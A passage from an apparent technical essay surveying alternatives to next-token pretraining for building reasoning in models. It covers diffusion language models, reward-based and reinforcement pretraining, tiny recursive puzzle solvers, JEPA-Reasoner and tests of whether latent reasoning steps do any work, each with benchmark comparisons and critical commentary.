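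In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that diffusion models needed 16 times as much computation as next-token models to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues reply that the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the true loss, and that likelihood is an indirect measure of skill. Both points are fair, and the second fits the other evidence that a model's average loss poorly predicts how well it reasons.

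A newer version, iLLaDA, was pretrained on 12 trillion tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model pretrained on 18 trillion.

| Test | iLLaDA base | Qwen2.5 base | iLLaDA tuned | Qwen2.5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
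| BIG-Bench Hard | 71.3 | 63.9 | – | – |

The base models averaged almost the same on eight tests, 63.9 for iLLaDA and 63.3 for Qwen2.5. This near-tie depends on which of Qwen's published scores are used, since the LLaDA paper lists 70.4 for the same Qwen model on BIG-Bench Hard. The tuned Qwen model is well ahead of the tuned iLLaDA. Nie and colleagues attribute this largely to Qwen's RL training, since iLLaDA had only supervised training. They also acknowledge that the two models' training was not fully matched.

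These diffusion models are the best evidence that broad reasoning ability does not require next-token prediction. They can solve maths problems, write programs and answer exam questions, and their training objective does not involve left-to-right prediction. Next-token prediction did influence LLaDA's training data, because its developers used small next-token models to choose the mixture of sources. Diffusion models also still learn to predict human text, so they could have the same bias towards probable answers.

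### Rewards for thinking before predicting

Developers could also keep the training text but reward the model for reasoning about it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a language model reads the start of a passage from the training corpus, writes a chain of thought, and then names the next token. It makes several attempts at each position. An attempt earns a reward only if the token matches the real text, so any passage can serve as a reasoning problem with a checkable answer.

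The reward replaces cross-entropy, but the model is still learning to predict the next token. If $c$ is the chain of thought and a correct prediction earns 1, the expected reward is

$$\sum_c P_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\,P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c)$$

which is simply the probability that the model names the correct next token after thinking. Training on this reward therefore raises the same kind of probability as before, but gives the model time to work something out first. Like other forms of RL, the method needs a model that already writes some useful thoughts.

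*RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning before prediction during pretraining. Its reward needs no separate checker and is "dense", meaning the model gets frequent feedback instead of one reward for a final answer. Its developers present it as an addition to pretraining that works on any text, from web pages to academic papers. Like *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, it is meant to make the model reason about text in general, not only about maths and code, so the resulting ability could be broad.

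Any comparison with ordinary pretraining has to count the computation used to write the thoughts. If a model writes eight thoughts of 500 tokens before predicting one token, it generates 4,000 tokens to learn from a single token of text. Much of that computation would be wasted on tokens that the model can't predict by reasoning. A fair test would give an ordinary model the same total computation, using it for more text or more parameters, and compare the two models' accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

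### The case against learning from text first

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose training models without next-token prediction from the start. They argue that it traps a model in a local optimum, where small changes no longer improve its reasoning even though a very different model would reason better. Most text gives conclusions without the thinking behind them, so a network can lower its loss by learning which words go together. Reinforcement learning then has to start from a model that has learned these associations.

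Their analogy is Go. AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through RL, but its successor AlphaZero started from random play and became stronger. The two systems differed in many other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a 9×9 board. One agent trained only by RL. The others first imitated games by the top 100 players, and some then continued with RL under a penalty for moving away from what they had learned:

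$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{imitation}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current way of playing and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

| Opponent | Games won by the RL-only agent |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then RL with β = 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then RL with β = 0.5 | 92% |

The penalty may explain much of this result. It discourages the agent from departing from the human play it learned to imitate, so a stronger penalty should make the agent easier to beat even if imitation creates no trap. The researchers concede that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same optimum. They defend the comparison by arguing that RL on language models usually needs such a penalty to stop the model from earning rewards with gibberish.

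They also tested a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about vectors. One question asks which of four vectors is at right angles to [−2, −1, 0], and the answer is [0, 0, 2].

| Training | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| RL only | 94% | 93% |
| Imitating answers, then RL | 100% | 80% |

After learning to imitate answers without steps, the model stopped working through the steps, so RL had no reasoning to reinforce. This supports the claim that such training can make later RL less effective. It doesn't show that next-token pretraining is harmful, because the model in the "RL only" row had also gone through it.

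The researchers' tests with two obscure programming languages are ambiguous for a similar reason. They gave six models the rules and asked for simple programs. In a language with eight commands, OpenAI's o1 wrote programs that printed two-letter words 64 to 71 per cent of the time, while no other model exceeded 13 per cent. But o1 almost never wrote a program that could sort five items. Han and colleagues take the failures as evidence that reasoning still depends on familiar text. o1's successes are also evidence that RL after next-token pretraining can reduce that dependence, though o1 did no better than several ordinary models in the other language.

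The largest obstacle to their proposal is that a random network rarely produces anything to reward. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, it has about one chance in $10^{46}$ of writing a particular ten-token solution, compared with about one in a billion with a vocabulary of only eight. They therefore propose starting with artificial tasks that use very few symbols and moving the trained network to language later. They did not train a language model this way, so their work doesn't show how broadly such reasoning would transfer or how much computation it would take.

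### Puzzles without language

Tiny Recursive Models come closer to removing text altogether, though they learn from correct solutions rather than rewards. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced them in *Less is More* (2025). They are networks with at most about 7 million parameters that solve grid puzzles such as Sudoku. Each network keeps a draft answer $y$ and some internal notes $z$, and repeatedly uses the same few layers $f$ to revise them for a puzzle $x$:

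$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

The model updates its notes several times for each new draft. It predicts all the cells of the grid together, and training compares its drafts with the correct solution. One version, trained on 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles and rearranged copies of them, solved 87 per cent of new puzzles. Another version solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which was more than several far larger language models managed at the time. It solved 8 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

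Solving a Sudoku requires intermediate results that the puzzle doesn't state, so it counts as reasoning under the definition used here. These networks learn to solve Sudoku without next-token prediction or human text. But a network trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze or a word problem, and the puzzles it learns from all have the same format. The comparison with language models doesn't control for computation or training data, since general language models weren't trained on these puzzles in the same way. A transformer trained on the same grids with the same computation would be a better comparison.

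### Predicting vectors instead of tokens

Another approach still produces text but does the reasoning in vectors. *JEPA-Reasoner* (Liu, Chen and Woodruff, 2026) splits a model into a Reasoner, which produces a chain of vectors, and a Talker, which turns the finished chain into text. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a kind of network that predicts representations rather than raw data. The Reasoner doesn't take the Talker's words as input, so a badly chosen word can't cause errors in later reasoning.

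The training depends on next-token prediction more than this design suggests. The Reasoner starts as an ordinary transformer with ordinary next-token pretraining. In the next stage, it learns to make its output vector $h$ point in the same direction as a target vector $h^*$:

$$L = 4\,\big(1 - \cos(h, h^*)\big)$$

The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the layer that turns tokens into vectors. In effect, the Reasoner still learns to predict what comes next in the text, but its loss compares vectors instead of probabilities. The Talker trains with cross-entropy on the tokens.

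The combined 0.9-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 per cent on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, while a transformer trained on the same data scored 20.8 per cent. The two models may not have used the same amount of computation, however, because the Reasoner and Talker train in separate stages. The paper's account of the results also contains mistakes. For example, it gives the improvement from five examples to eight as 131.7 per cent, but its scores of 39.4 and 51.9 imply 32 per cent.

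Results on an artificial grammar are less favourable. With clean input, the plain transformer predicted the second symbol of a continuation correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the new model. When the researchers corrupted 30 per cent of the input, the new model lost less of its accuracy than the transformer did. It was then slightly more accurate on the third and fourth symbols, but still less accurate on the first two. The design may make a model more robust without making it generally better at prediction.

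A smaller version found 99.9 per cent of routes through binary trees up to four levels deep, a task much like the star graph. Liu and colleagues give no score for an ordinary transformer on these trees, so the result doesn't show that predicting vectors overcomes the star-graph problem. Next-token training is also most likely to succeed on short paths like these.

### Whether latent steps do any work

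Reasoning in vectors instead of written words, often called latent reasoning, makes it harder to tell whether a model is using its extra steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested two latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI. Both take the vector from the network's last layer and feed it back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. Both start from pretrained language models and learn from written solutions, so neither removes next-token prediction from training.

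The latent steps seem to help on ProsQA, a logic task with many misleading paths. GPT-2 scored 98 per cent with Coconut, 76 per cent when trained to answer immediately and 74 per cent with written steps. Coconut's developers suggested that the latent vectors let the model explore several paths at once.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked this by ending the latent reasoning early. On ProsQA and a second logic task, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models that reasoned in words still needed 47 to 98 per cent of their steps. The latent models therefore don't need the latent steps for any search they perform on these tasks.

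The advantage seems to come from training instead. The latent models had learned from full written solutions, while the models that answered immediately had never seen any. The researchers therefore trained models that could each answer immediately, with latent steps or with written steps, so that all three modes shared the same training. In these models, using latent steps rather than answering immediately made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points on either logic task.

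On arithmetic problems, however, the original latent models did need some of their steps, and the contents of those steps often made sense. One problem involves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted Coconut's vectors into their most similar words, they found 30, then 40, then 70, the two subtotals and the answer. Across the models, this method recovered a complete correct solution for 65 to 93 per cent of the problems the models got right.

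Such a trace shows that the vectors contain the intermediate results, but like any probe, it doesn't prove that the model uses them. In the models with three modes, the effect of latent steps on arithmetic accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9, compared with answering immediately. Accuracy was 3.5 to 29.3 points higher with written steps than with latent ones.

The same check would be useful for JEPA-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues found that the Talker wrote nonsense when they replaced the Reasoner's vectors with noise, and that it switched from writing about Francis Bacon to writing about Jean-Paul Sartre when they gave it vectors from a passage about Sartre. This shows that the Talker depends on the vectors for its content. To test whether the Reasoner works through a problem step by step, researchers could change one intermediate vector, such as the one for a subtotal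 in a sum, let the Reasoner continue from there, and see whether the final answer changes to match.
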